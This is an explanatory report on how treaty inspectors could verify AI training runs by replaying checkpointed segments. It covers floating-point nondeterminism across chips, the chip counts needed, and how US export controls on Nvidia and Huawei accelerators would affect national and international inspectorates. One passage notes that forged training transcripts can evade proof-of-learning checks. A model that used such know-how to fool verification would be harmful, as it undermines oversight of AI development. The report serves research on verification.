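# Export Controls and the Supply of Rival States' AI Chips to Treaty Inspectors

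## Why would treaty inspectors need a rival state's chips?

Companies train advanced AI systems on AI accelerators, chips designed for training and running AI models. The largest training runs use many thousands of these chips for weeks or months. Inspectors enforcing a treaty that limited AI development could therefore look for the chips, but finding them would not show what they had computed. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, points out that a harmful model and a beneficial one need the same hardware and differ at most in their code and data.

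In a proposed check called replay, a treaty party reports a training run to inspectors, with records of its code, data and intermediate states. The inspectors rerun part of it and compare their result with the recorded one. The comparison is most exact on the same kind of chip as the original run used, but trade policy can make that chip hard to get. US rules restrict sales of advanced Nvidia chips to China, Beijing discourages its companies from buying Nvidia chips in favor of domestic ones, and US guidance treats the use of Huawei's AI chips as legally risky. Inspectors could therefore have a treaty right to replay a run but no lawful way to get the chips for it.

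No such treaty or inspectorate exists, and no agency ruling settles how export law would apply to one. The answer has to be inferred from the rules now in force.

### How replay works

The procedure depends on records that the developer makes while training is under way. Shavit calls the full set a training transcript. In outline:

1. The developer saves the training code and settings, including the random seed (the number from which the software derives its "random" choices), and the exact order in which the model received its data.
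2. At intervals the developer also saves a checkpoint. This is a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, together with the internal state of the algorithm that adjusts them.
3. The developer gives the inspectors a cryptographic hash of these records. A hash is a short fingerprint that would no longer match if anyone altered the records later, and it discloses nothing of their content.
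4. The inspectors pick a segment between two neighboring checkpoints, load the earlier one, and run the recorded data through the recorded code for the same number of steps.
5. They compare the weights they obtain with the later checkpoint. If W is the recorded set of weights and W′ the recomputed set, the segment passes when the distance between them, ‖W − W′‖, is smaller than a tolerance ε.

The core of this method comes from research by Jia and colleagues on "proof of learning", which they designed to settle who owns a model. Inspectors rerun only segments of the training because a full rerun would take as much computing as the original. The less the developer has falsified, the more likely a sample is to miss it. If one segment in ten were false, inspectors who drew 30 at random would have about a 4 percent chance of missing all the false ones. If the developer needed to falsify just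 one segment in a thousand, that chance would rise to 97 percent.

Choosing which segments to check is therefore difficult, and other researchers have built forged transcripts that evade the original proof-of-learning test. Treaty inspectors would face a stronger adversary, since Shavit assumes a state that knows the true transcript and may use more computing on a forgery than the run itself used. The paper leaves a provably secure method as an open problem. One simple defense is for inspectors to require that every run start from weights generated by a known procedure and a short seed, which prevents a developer from passing off the second half of a long run as a separate short one. Another is for the developer to commit to its data and settings before training starts, but this works poorly for online reinforcement learning, where the run itself produces the training data.

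Replay alone tests only whether a declared run happened as the developer described. To catch undeclared runs, Shavit also proposes firmware that makes each chip log occasional snapshots of the weights in its memory, and a registry of who owns which chips.

Developers will not hand their weights and data to a rival government, so Shavit proposes doing the rerun on a "trusted cluster", a set of chips that both sides trust, with no connection to any outside network. The developer loads the real records there, the cluster checks them against the hashes, and the inspectors learn whether the segments matched. Export controls could keep an inspectorate from assembling this cluster.

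### Why the make of chip matters

Computers round numbers after each operation, so the order of operations affects the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. Adding the two 4s first gives a total of 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Different makes of chip split long sums differently and run different software to compute them. Each training step then builds on the rounded results of the previous one.

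Repeated runs gradually drift apart even on the same kind of hardware, so the test needs a tolerance, ε. Using a different chip adds to the drift, and inspectors must then either fail honest developers or raise ε, which gives a forger more room. Inspectors can keep ε small by using matching hardware, meaning chips, interconnect and software close enough to the original for a replay to reproduce the original results. How close the match must be has to be determined by measurement.

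### Two families of hardware, and a need in both directions

Nvidia's accelerators run on CUDA, its own programming platform, and the libraries written for it. In China, Huawei makes the Ascend series, which has a separate software platform, and Cambricon and several smaller companies make other accelerators. Developers can often port code between these chip families, but the low-level routines that determine the order of the arithmetic do not carry over.

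An inspectorate that wanted to replay a training run would want the same kind of chips the run used, such as Ascend chips for a Chinese run or Nvidia chips of the right generation for an American one. But the most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese buyers can get under license is the H200, a second-tier product, according to remarks by US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A Chinese team with many H200s would still lack matching hardware for an American run on Nvidia's top-tier chips.

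Replay depends on the hardware used in the particular declared run, which the developer's country does not fully determine. Chinese developers own Nvidia chips too, and some American runs use Google's or AMD's accelerators.

### Who the inspectors are

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed et al., 2024) allows for either national or international inspectors, and arms control has precedents for both. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites on behalf of its member states. Under New START, American and Russian teams inspected each other's missiles and bombers, with 18 inspections a year for each side. National teams need to be considered separately under export law, because a US team and a Chinese team would face nearly opposite obstacles.

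An international organization would probably have American and Chinese staff and might be based in a third country. Its access to Nvidia chips would depend on where it put them, who could use them, and whether an existing exception for international inspectorates covered it.

A US national team could buy Nvidia chips and run them at home without exporting anything. The hard parts would be getting and using Huawei's chips, and taking American equipment into China if the treaty required replay on site.

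A Chinese national team could get Ascend chips at home but would face US controls on Nvidia chips. Moving abroad would probably not exempt the team, because under the headquarters rule the United States applies its China chip controls to entities headquartered in China wherever they operate.

### The vocabulary of US export control

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) govern US exports of commercial and dual-use goods, including AI chips. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces them. Whether a transaction needs permission depends on the item, its destination, its recipient and its use.

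| Term | Meaning | Example for an inspectorate |
|---|---|---|
| License | BIS's permission for a particular transaction, with named items and parties | An Nvidia distributor applies to ship 500 chips to a replay site |
| License exception | A standing permission to export without an individual license if the exporter meets stated conditions | License Exception GOV, for governments and certain international inspectorates |
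| Control-list entry | A coded description of goods, software or technology that the EAR control | 3A090 for advanced AI chips, 4A090 for computers that contain them |
| Country group | A list of countries that share the same treatment under certain rules | Group D:5, the arms-embargoed destinations, which includes China |
| Reexport | Shipment of an item subject to the EAR from one foreign country to another | An inspectorate moves Nvidia servers from Switzerland to China |
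| Foreign direct product rule | A provision that extends the EAR to certain foreign-made goods produced with US technology, software or equipment | A chip made in Taiwan can need a US license although it never enters the United States |

The last two terms extend US control beyond the US border. Shavit suggests that servers chosen for inspection could be moved to a neutral site if a state did not want inspectors inside its data centers. Moving Nvidia servers from a Chinese data center to a site in Singapore would be a reexport, even if both governments supported the move. The foreign direct product rule may also apply to chips designed in China, since they may be made with American tools or software.

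### What the verification studies propose

Researchers disagree about how much weight replay should carry. Wasil and colleagues do not include it among the ten methods they examine, which range from satellite imagery and whistleblowers to inspections and chip location tracking. The closest is a visit to an AI developer, where inspectors audit training transcripts, review code and interview staff. They could do this without any accelerators. But reading a transcript does not establish that the recorded steps produced the recorded model, which is what replay is meant to check.

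In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) include recomputation in what they call compute accounting. A data center keeps a register of what its chips have done. A verifier confirms the register, in part by rerunning some declared workloads in a data center that all parties trust, and then checks that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. Scher and Thiergart call such shared infrastructure "a tall order", mainly because each side must believe the infrastructure will not leak secrets.

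They also describe checks that don't require replay. One is a cap on the data that can pass between groups of chips, low enough to hamper large training runs but high enough for a finished model to answer users. Another is a tamper-resistant processor beside each chip that compares the chip's memory with the declared workload. Most of the mechanisms they review still need years of development. Shavit, who concedes that maintaining compatible clusters "may prove quite challenging", suggests that inspectors could ask the developer further questions about a segment and have it compute the answers in its own data center. A neutral cluster would still have to confirm some of the results, but it might be much smaller.

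All this work discusses export controls, but as an aid to verification or as something to bargain over. Scher and Thiergart observe that controls concentrate computing power in fewer countries, which reduces the number of governments whose participation is crucial. Shavit suggests that a verified agreement on permitted uses might allow Washington to relax its restrictions on China. Wasil and colleagues cite US checks on the end use of exported defense goods as a model for tracking chips. These arguments do not cover the possibility that the same controls might keep chips from the inspectors, and Shavit's section on the trusted cluster does not specify who would supply its hardware.

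### The diplomatic position in late 2026

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI risk, but they have not agreed to limit or declare training runs. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) described a September 2026 meeting as the first AI dialogue between the two governments. After President Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, the White House said that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) reported that the two sides also agreed on a channel for handling AI-related incidents.

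Bessent set out the aims of the dialogue before the next summit, in remarks carried by Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. The two governments were to compare how they test advanced models, warn each other directly of serious incidents, avoid misreading each other and keep people in charge of decisions. Comparing testing methods is the closest of these to verification, but it would not give either side a right to inspect the other.

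Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. According to the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. Trump told reporters the next day that the two had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of their content or timing.

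The most specific result came from Bessent, who said both leaders wanted a human involved in any major military operation. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that this understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks, and TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Trump has also said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. If he maintains that position, a bilateral arrangement with national inspection teams looks more likely than a new international agency, and national teams have the most difficulty getting the rival's chips.

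Chip policy moved in the other direction that same week. On November 16, three days before the summit, the Commerce Department tightened controls on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centers that Chinese companies rent. Trump said after the trip that he wanted only "older chips" sold to China and could also accept selling none. The dispute over AI chips and export controls is still open, and he and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

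## What must match, and how many chips would that take?

An inspectorate that buys the right chip can still get a different result if it installs the wrong library or splits the model across a different number of chips. Most of these differences come from the order in which the hardware and software add numbers.

Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, give an example in which a tiny difference of this kind grows when the software stores the result. Adding 10.02, 13.162813186645508 and 0.2 in that order in 32-bit arithmetic gives about 23.3828144. Adding the first and third before the second gives 23.3828125. The two sums are only about two millionths apart, but AI software often stores its results in 16 bits, and 16-bit values of this size are 1/64 apart. The first sum is just above the midpoint between two of these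 values and rounds up to 23.390625, while the second is exactly on the midpoint and rounds down to 23.375, which makes the gap about 8,000 times larger.

### What can change the result

In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) ran language models on rented Nvidia chips and compared the outputs bit for bit. The tests covered inference (running a finished model), which is easier to reproduce than training. Repeated runs matched exactly when the chip model, software, number format and way the language model was split across chips stayed the same, even on A100 cards from two cloud companies. The exceptions were a few routines that add partial results in whatever order they arrive. Training uses such routines more often, but developers can choose slower or newer alternatives that add results in a fixed order.

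The main sources of mismatch are:

- Chip model. Nvidia chips multiply matrices in circuits called tensor cores, and the circuit determines how many products they add at once. In an A100, the basic unit adds eight products to a running total. According to Khattak and Mikaitis (2025), in *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*, these circuits do not follow the usual standard for computer arithmetic, and a single instruction can give different results on different generations.
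- Number and layout of chips. Splitting each layer of a model among several chips changes the sums. Placing whole layers on different chips does not: Cankaya got identical outputs from one, two and four A100s.
- Interconnect. In training, groups of chips process different data and then add up their gradients, the corrections to the model's weights. The order depends on the number of groups, the network between them and the communication software.
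- Batch size, the number of inputs that a chip processes together. Libraries pick different routines for different sizes.
- Libraries and compiler. On A100s, moving from version 11.8 of Nvidia's CUDA software to 12.1 changed a model's internal values by 1 to 5 percent, but moving from 12.8 to 12.9 changed nothing. A compiler can also merge a multiplication and an addition, so that the chip rounds once instead of twice.
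- Firmware. Minor differences had no effect in Cankaya's tests, but inspectors would still want to record the version.

### Experiments that changed the chip

Inspectors need the same type of chip as the original run used for the simplest check, which is to repeat an ordinary training run and compare the weights bit for bit. Srivastava and colleagues tested this on three Nvidia chips, the A40, Titan XP and RTX 2080 Ti. They trained an image classifier with 23 million weights and fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. With the same software, random seed and deterministic settings, repeated runs on one type of chip gave identical weights. Runs on different types gave weights that moved further apart as training continued.

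They computed in 64-bit arithmetic and rounded to 32 bits after each layer, which removes most small differences. Rounding alone failed because two chips' results sometimes fall on opposite sides of a midpoint, as in the three-number sum. The trainer therefore also logs which way it rounded when a result was close to a midpoint, and the auditor copies those choices. With the log, the weights matched exactly for every pairing of the three chips. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual and auditing 1.3 to 1.7 times, and the compressed log for GPT-2 was about 20 megabytes per training step.

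A serious drawback for a treaty is that the developer must adopt this method before the run starts, because it changes the original arithmetic. The method is also unproven at scale. The models tested were thousands of times smaller than today's largest, and the paper leaves training across many chips to future work.

Statistical checks tolerate a change of chip better. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) tested one for inference. A language model picks each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random, so a verifier with the same random seed should nearly always pick the same token as the company that ran the model. In the paper's tests, more than 98 percent of tokens matched. The verifier scores each mismatch by how strongly its own copy of the model preferred a different token, then averages the scores over many tokens.

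Karvonen and colleagues ran three models on A100s and H200s, singly and in groups of four, and generated about a million tokens in each setup. They then introduced deliberate faults. Within about 300 tokens, the check identified a model compressed to 4-bit weights. For the two smaller models, mixing the chip types made almost no difference. For the third, which had 30 billion weights, the variation among honest setups hid the two smallest faults, one of them a slight increase in the randomness setting. The check found both when the verifier used the same chips, layout and software as the company, or when it gave more weight to rare, large mismatches.

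This check works partly because the verifier feeds in the recorded text, so a difference at one token does not carry over into the next. When the same model generates text freely, its output soon differs between types of hardware. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) cites experiments by Yuan and colleagues in which reasoning models diverged on essentially every problem within about 100 tokens when the chip type, chip count or batch size changed. Training resembles free generation, because differences build up until the next checkpoint.

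A third approach needs no AI chips at the time of the check. Cankaya wrote software that runs on ordinary processors and imitates how Nvidia chips round numbers. For one of the two main kinds of block in a small language model, it reproduced the results of the A100, L40, L40S and H100 bit for bit. It also matched all 71 million values in a test of the other kind. *Hawkeye* (2026) aims to do the same for tensor-core multiplication. But Cankaya's emulator relies on detailed measurements of real chips, including a 4-gigabyte table of one instruction's output for every possible input, so an inspectorate would still need a few chips of each type to measure. The emulator also does not yet cover training.

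Some designers require matching chips. *EigenAI* (2026), which describes a system for verifiable inference, concludes that exact results require a single chip architecture. All of these experiments used Nvidia hardware. None tested Huawei's Ascend chips or replayed a training run of the size a treaty would cover.

### A worked chip count

The number of chips depends on the size of the declared run, the share that inspectors replay and how long they take. Suppose a developer trained a model on 16,384 H100s and inspectors want to replay 1 percent of the computation over the same length of time. The calculation assumes that:

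- the inspectors also use H100s, and these work as fast as the developer's did
- no chip fails or stands idle
- one cluster serves both sides
- every part of the run takes equal effort to replay.

One percent of 16,384 is 163.84, so the inspectors need 164 chips.

The way the developer divided the model sets the minimum number of chips needed for a replay. Suppose one copy of the model spans 128 chips, with each layer split among eight chips and the layers spread over 16 such groups. The full run then has 128 copies, which process different data at each step. An inspectorate with 128 chips can hold one copy and work through the 128 shares of data in turn, adding the gradients in the order that the original network used. Replaying one hour of the original run would take 128 hours, or more than five days, and replaying 1 percent of it would take 1.28 times as long as the whole run. In a cluster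 of 164 chips, the remaining 36 would be too few to hold a second copy but could serve as spares.

US rules measure computing power in total processing performance (TPP), roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of those operations. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or about 15,800 TPP. Shavit uses a rounded speed, which would give 16,000 TPP. At 15,800 TPP each, 164 chips have an aggregate TPP of about 2.6 million, and the 128-chip minimum has about 2.0 million.

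The same method gives totals for other sampling rates, and for a fleet of 200,000 H100s that does nothing but declared training:

| Share replayed | Chips for the 16,384-chip run | Aggregate TPP | Chips if rounded up to whole model copies | Chips for the 200,000-chip fleet | Aggregate TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 17 | 0.27 million | 128 | 200 | 3.2 million |
| 1% | 164 | 2.6 million | 256 | 2,000 | 32 million |
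| 5% | 820 | 13 million | 896 | 10,000 | 158 million |
| 10% | 1,639 | 26 million | 1,664 | 20,000 | 316 million |

For comparison, a US legal threshold of 12 million TPP, which matters for facilities in third countries, corresponds to about 760 H100s.

No treaty or standard sets the rate at 1 percent. Shavit expects the cost of verification to grow in proportion to the developer's computing and thinks developers would accept an overhead of 1 percent much more readily than one of 20 percent. Cankaya's working draft *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* suggests keeping the cost of the whole verification system below 10 percent of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1 percent.

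The assurance from replaying 1 percent of a run depends on how many segments the run has. With 10,000 segments, inspectors would replay 100. If one segment in 100 were false, they would have a 63 percent chance of drawing at least one false segment. Raising that to 95 percent would take about 300 segments, or 3 percent of the run, and 492 chips. If the developer saved ten times as many checkpoints, the same 300 segments would make up only 0.3 percent of the run, and a single 128-chip copy could replay them with time to spare. But the checkpoints would need ten times as much storage. Each checkpoint of a large model may take up terabytes, so 100,000 of them could fill hundreds of petabytes.

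The count would rise from 164 chips to 246 if replay needed 1.5 times as much computing as the original work, which is within the range Srivastava and colleagues measured for auditors. Another of Cankaya's working papers, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, recommends at least three separate clusters, one trusted by each side and one by a third party. The count would triple if each cluster needed its own matching accelerators.

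Even if someone extended emulation to training, it would not remove the need for accelerators. Cankaya puts a current high-end server processor at about 27 trillion operations per second and allows for at least a tenfold overhead. At those figures, matching the peak speed of 164 H100s would take about 60,000 processors.

Checking a model's answers to users takes far fewer chips, because inspectors can sample individual answers. Cankaya calculates that 3,200 samples give a 96 percent chance of catching a company that misreports one record in a thousand, however many records it has. A real fleet spends part of its time answering users, so a flat 1 percent of the fleet would be more than inspectors needed to check that work.

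### What an inspectorate would have to hold

These counts are for a single type of chip. Developers run several generations side by side and add new ones, while inspectors may also need to check runs from earlier years. For each type of hardware that appears in declared runs, an inspectorate would need:

- enough accelerators to hold at least one copy of the largest model trained on them, in servers with the same internal connections
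- the network adapters, switches and cables to reproduce the original layout
- host computers, and storage for checkpoints and training data
- spare accelerators, memory, power supplies and network parts
- an archive of drivers, firmware, compilers, mathematical and communication libraries, and training frameworks, in every version that a declared run used
- the developer's own routines and settings, including batch sizes and the division of the model, which the developer would have to supply for each run
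- time on the cluster for test runs, to measure how much honest results vary.

Spares matter because a model copy stops working when any of its chips fails. If 5 percent of chips failed each year, a 128-chip copy would lose about six a year. A substitute from another generation could do the model's arithmetic differently. Even a substitute from the same generation needs testing. The H200 is from the same generation as the H100 and has more memory, but none of the experiments above compared the two.

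Software needs continuing support for a similar reason. Nvidia does not publish the source code of its main matrix library, and Cankaya found no obvious pattern in how the library chooses among its routines. An inspectorate could not reliably rebuild the library from a description, so it would need the original versions, working drivers for them and the manufacturer's help when something broke. New chips would also need new libraries, and anyone using an emulator would have to repeat the measurements.

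Older chips therefore do not equip an inspectorate for a newer fleet. The A100 has no hardware for the 8-bit floating-point arithmetic that the H100 introduced, and the H100 has none for the 4-bit formats of Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell. Newer chips also have more memory, so developers can fit a copy of a model on fewer of them, which changes the layout that inspectors must reproduce. An inspectorate with 164 H100s could replay H100 runs, but when the developer moved to Blackwell, the inspectorate would have to buy new chips and obtain any export license they required.

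## When does US law stop an inspectorate from getting Nvidia chips?

US controls on Nvidia's AI chips would restrict an inspectorate only in some places. It could probably buy a server for an office in Vienna without a license, but it would need a license to take the same server to Shanghai.

In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule broadened the controls by introducing a worldwide license requirement for advanced AI chips. That May, BIS announced it would not enforce the requirement, and it formally rescinded the rule in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that the older restrictions based on country and use remain.

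BIS wrote these rules mainly for commercial trade, so how they apply to an inspectorate is a matter of inference.

### The five tests

An exporter starts with the chip's control-list entry. Paragraph a of entry 3A090 covers the most powerful chips, and its main threshold is a TPP of 4,800. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, is just above that at about 5,000. The H100 and H200 have a TPP of 15,832, according to the National Law Review (2026). Paragraph b covers some less powerful data-center chips. Entry 4A090 covers computers that contain such chips, and BIS (2023) added ".z" paragraphs to nine other entries to cover other products that contain them. Buying servers assembled abroad would not avoid the controls, because a foreign-made 3A090 chip that is subject to the EAR remains so when it is built into a foreign-made server, according to a second National Law Review article (2026). The controls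 therefore likely cover all the Nvidia data-center chips that an inspectorate would need to replay a large recent run.

Sending these chips to Macau or to a country in group D:1, D:4 or D:5 requires a license, unless the country is also in group A:5 or A:6, which contain US allies and partners. China includes Hong Kong for this purpose, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The November rule added five countries where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, including Singapore. Shipments to the United Arab Emirates also need a license, with an exception for certain preapproved entities, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Austria and Switzerland are outside all these groups.

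Some exports that require a license are likely to get one. In 2023 BIS adopted a presumption of approval for controlled destinations other than D:5 countries and Macau, unless the recipient was headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. For exports to D:5 countries and Macau, it adopted a presumption of denial, which means it will normally refuse a license.

Under the third test, the headquarters rule, an exporter needs a license to supply these chips to any entity headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered there, wherever the entity operates. The law firm Hogan Lovells gives the example of a Chinese cloud provider located in another country. BIS introduced the requirement in November 2023. After the AI Diffusion Rule moved part of it to a different section, exporters asked whether BIS still enforced it. BIS confirmed that it did in *Guidance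 Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

BIS now also applies the headquarters rule to some rented chips. In its view, an exporter already needed a license if a company from a D:5 country had remote use of more than half of a data center's computing power. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether BIS has the statutory authority for all of its new controls on remote access. BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to the EAR, and it had supported a bill to extend its powers, which Congress has not passed.

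The fourth test is how the chips will be used. The EAR restrict exports for weapons of mass destruction, for military and military-intelligence purposes in certain countries, and for supercomputers in China. The November rule adds data centers that provide more than 12 million TPP to companies from D:5 countries. Replay could be confused with training because it repeats training steps. In May 2025 BIS described training AI models for companies headquartered in D:5 countries as a possible sign of weapons or military-intelligence use, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. Inspectors who reran part of a Chinese company's training would be checking the model, not developing it for the company, but a careful exporter would want BIS to confirm that distinction in writing.

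Finally, the exporter checks every party against restricted lists. The most important is the Entity List, which names foreign organizations that need a license for many or all items subject to the EAR. Huawei has been on it since 2019, so putting an inspectorate's cluster in a Huawei data center would add an obstacle. In September 2025, the "Affiliates Rule" extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, but BIS then suspended the rule for a year. Lowenstein Sandler's *One-Year Suspension Of End-User Controls For Affiliates Of Listed Entities* (2025) gives November 10, 2026 as the date of its return. Unless BIS extended the suspension, exporters must now check each party's owners as well as its name.

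### An international body in Vienna

An international inspectorate based in Vienna would probably need no license to get 164 H100s, the number needed to replay 1 percent of a 16,384-chip run. Austria is outside the controlled country groups, and Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) confirms that data centers in Europe may still buy US chips for ordinary customers. The cluster's aggregate TPP of 2.6 million is also well below the 12 million threshold.

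The main doubt is whether Chinese membership would make the inspectorate Chinese under the headquarters rule. The rule refers to where an entity and its "ultimate parent company" are headquartered, and does not mention membership. A treaty organization with many member states has no parent company.

BIS's wording in another provision supports this narrow reading. Laboratories that test chips bound for China must be headquartered in the United States and must also not be "under the control of" an entity headquartered in a D:5 country. The headquarters rule has no such control test, although BIS evidently knew how to write one.

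The November rule, however, expects exporters to find out whether persons in D:5 countries directly or indirectly own or control any of a data center's customers. An exporter might be just as cautious about an organization in which China had half the votes. The doubt would be greatest for a US-Chinese commission with offices in both capitals, since BIS could treat Beijing as one of its headquarters. The treaty could reduce the risk by giving the organization a single headquarters outside the D:5 countries, and the exporter could ask BIS for an advisory opinion before shipping.

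### The same body's branch in China

A branch in China would need a license for all of these chips, because the destination alone requires one. The branch's international status would not change that unless License Exception GOV applied.

For H200-class chips, the licensing decision could depend on how the branch gets them. If the branch ordered them directly from the United States, BIS would review the application case by case under a rule it issued in January 2026. If the Vienna office sent its own H200s to the branch, the shipment would be a reexport, and BIS still applies a presumption of denial to reexports to China, according to the rule's preamble in the Federal Register (2026). The same presumption applies to transfers within China, such as a purchase from a Chinese company.

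This would make a shared stock of chips difficult to run. An inspectorate might want to keep its accelerators in Vienna and send them to whichever country it was inspecting. Each shipment to China would need permission from BIS, which would normally refuse, even for chips that it might have licensed for export directly from the United States.

### A Chinese national inspectorate abroad

A Chinese government team with an office in Vienna would pass the destination test but probably fail the headquarters test. The headquarters rule applies to any "entity" headquartered in China, which seems to include an agency run from Beijing. However, the rule's wording on parent companies suggests that BIS had businesses in mind.

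The January 2026 rule covers only end users located in China or Macau, so it would not help this team. BIS would therefore apply a presumption of denial to an order of H200s for the Vienna office, even though it would review the same order for Beijing case by case.

The inspectorate might also use chips in the United States. The November rule does not cover data centers there, as the National Law Review points out, because their chips have not left the country. Chinese inspectors could in principle replay an American run on these chips without anyone exporting the hardware, but China would then have to trust a cluster on American soil.

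### A US team carrying chips into China

American inspectors who took chips to China would be exporting them, even if they guarded the chips throughout and brought them home. Technicians who travel with their equipment often use License Exception TMP, which covers temporary exports and has a provision for tools of the trade, but that provision is not available for 3A090 and 4A090 items going to China. For these items, the July 2026 version of eCFR's *Restrictions on all License Exceptions* allows only the part of TMP that covers goods sent abroad for inspection, testing, calibration or repair. The inspectors would be taking their chips to China to carry out an inspection, not to have the chips inspected.

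The list also includes exceptions for replacement parts and certain software, but these would not cover a first shipment of accelerators. Part of License Exception GOV, which is also on the list, looks more promising for a US government team. The November rule removed two license exceptions, but neither had been available for sending these chips to China.

Without an exception, the team would need a license. H200s might qualify for case-by-case review, though the rule does not make clear whether "end-users located in China" includes Americans on a temporary visit. Applications for more powerful chips would face a presumption of denial. The US government could overcome that presumption more easily than a foreign inspectorate, because the applicant and the licensing agency would both be part of it.

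### Chinese staff and "deemed exports"

US export law can apply to what an inspectorate's Chinese staff learn as well as to what the organization buys. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, describes a deemed export as the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person within the United States. The EAR treat this as an export to the person's own country. They treat a release abroad to someone from a third country similarly, as a deemed reexport, so the rules could also apply to releases to a Chinese employee in Vienna.

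An inspector can start a replay, read the logs and compare two sets of weights without receiving the technology to design or make Nvidia's chips. Technical support carries a greater risk, because Nvidia's engineers might need to show the inspectors unpublished source code or design documents to explain why two results failed to match. Nvidia would then have to find the control-list entry for that material and determine whether a Chinese national could receive it. The answer may differ between entries, since BIS has excluded deemed exports from some of its controls to avoid disrupting research.

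The inspectorate could reduce the risk by giving its staff only compiled software and public documentation. It could also reserve some support work for certain nationalities, but China might object because the inspectorate is supposed to be impartial.

The November rule removed entry 4E091, which the AI Diffusion Rule had created for the weights of certain advanced models. If BIS had kept and enforced the entry, an American developer might have needed a license to load its checkpoints onto a cluster in Vienna.

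### The January 2026 rule on H200-class chips

In December 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of the H200 to China. BIS (2026) put the policy into effect on January 15, replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some chips. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and the exporter must ship it from the United States to an end user in China or Macau. The H200 and H100 are well below the TPP limit, and AMD's MI325X is just below it at 20,919. The policy is still in force after the November rule.

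Case-by-case review does not guarantee approval. The applicant, usually the seller, must also certify that the sale meets a series of conditions:

| Condition | Could an inspectorate meet it? |
|---|---|
| Exports of the product to China and Macau, measured in aggregate TPP, are no more than 50 percent of shipments to US customers for use in the United States | Probably, but the seller's other Chinese sales count toward the same cap |
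| The sale does not delay US orders or divert factory capacity from chips for US users | Probably, for a small order |
| An independent laboratory tests the chips in the United States before export | Yes, if the other treaty parties accept the laboratory's role |
| The buyer explains how it screens users, and the applicant lists certain remote users, including Chinese ones | Yes, if the inspectorate controls who can log in |
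| The chips are not for military or weapons use, and no prohibited party takes part or gets remote access | Depends on the inspectorate's staff and premises |
| A buyer that provides computing power to others does not pass on model weights trained on the chips to undisclosed users without BIS's permission | Unclear |
| The applicant describes the buyer's physical security | Yes |

The 50 percent cap should rarely matter for an order of this size. If Nvidia had shipped one million H200s to US customers, it could export 500,000 to China, and 164 chips would use about 0.03 percent of that allowance. But if commercial buyers had already used up the allowance, the inspectorate would have to wait, because the rule does not reserve a share for anyone.

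The ban on military users could exclude a national team drawn from the armed forces. A civilian agency would find it easier to comply. The Entity List could be a problem for any inspectorate that needed to work at a listed developer's site, since the applicant must certify that no listed party is involved in the transaction.

The condition on model weights was written for cloud companies, but it could also apply to a replay cluster on which developers load their own code. Replay produces a new copy of part of the developer's work, and the inspectorate might have to return that copy or show it to the other treaty party. The inspectorate could name the expected recipients in its license application. If it did not yet know which companies it would inspect, it might have to ask BIS for permission later. The US government would then learn about some inspections in advance and could block them.

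The third-party testing laboratory must be headquartered in the United States and have no financial stake in the sale. It confirms the chips' computing performance, memory and connection speeds, and may do so by testing a sample of each batch. It does not have to look for hidden changes to the hardware. China would probably want to examine the chips itself before accepting results from them, since they would have passed through an American laboratory.

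The testing requirement also adds to the cost. Factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's advanced chips, so the requirement means these chips must enter the United States before they can go to China. Eligible H200s face a 25 percent tariff on entry, according to the Financial Express (2026). Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that the tariff uses the same performance thresholds as the licensing rule. The tariff corresponds to the 25 percent payment that Trump had demanded for the US government. If an H200 cost $30,000, the tariff on 164 of them would be about $1.2 million, which would be an expense for an inspectorate but not a legal barrier.

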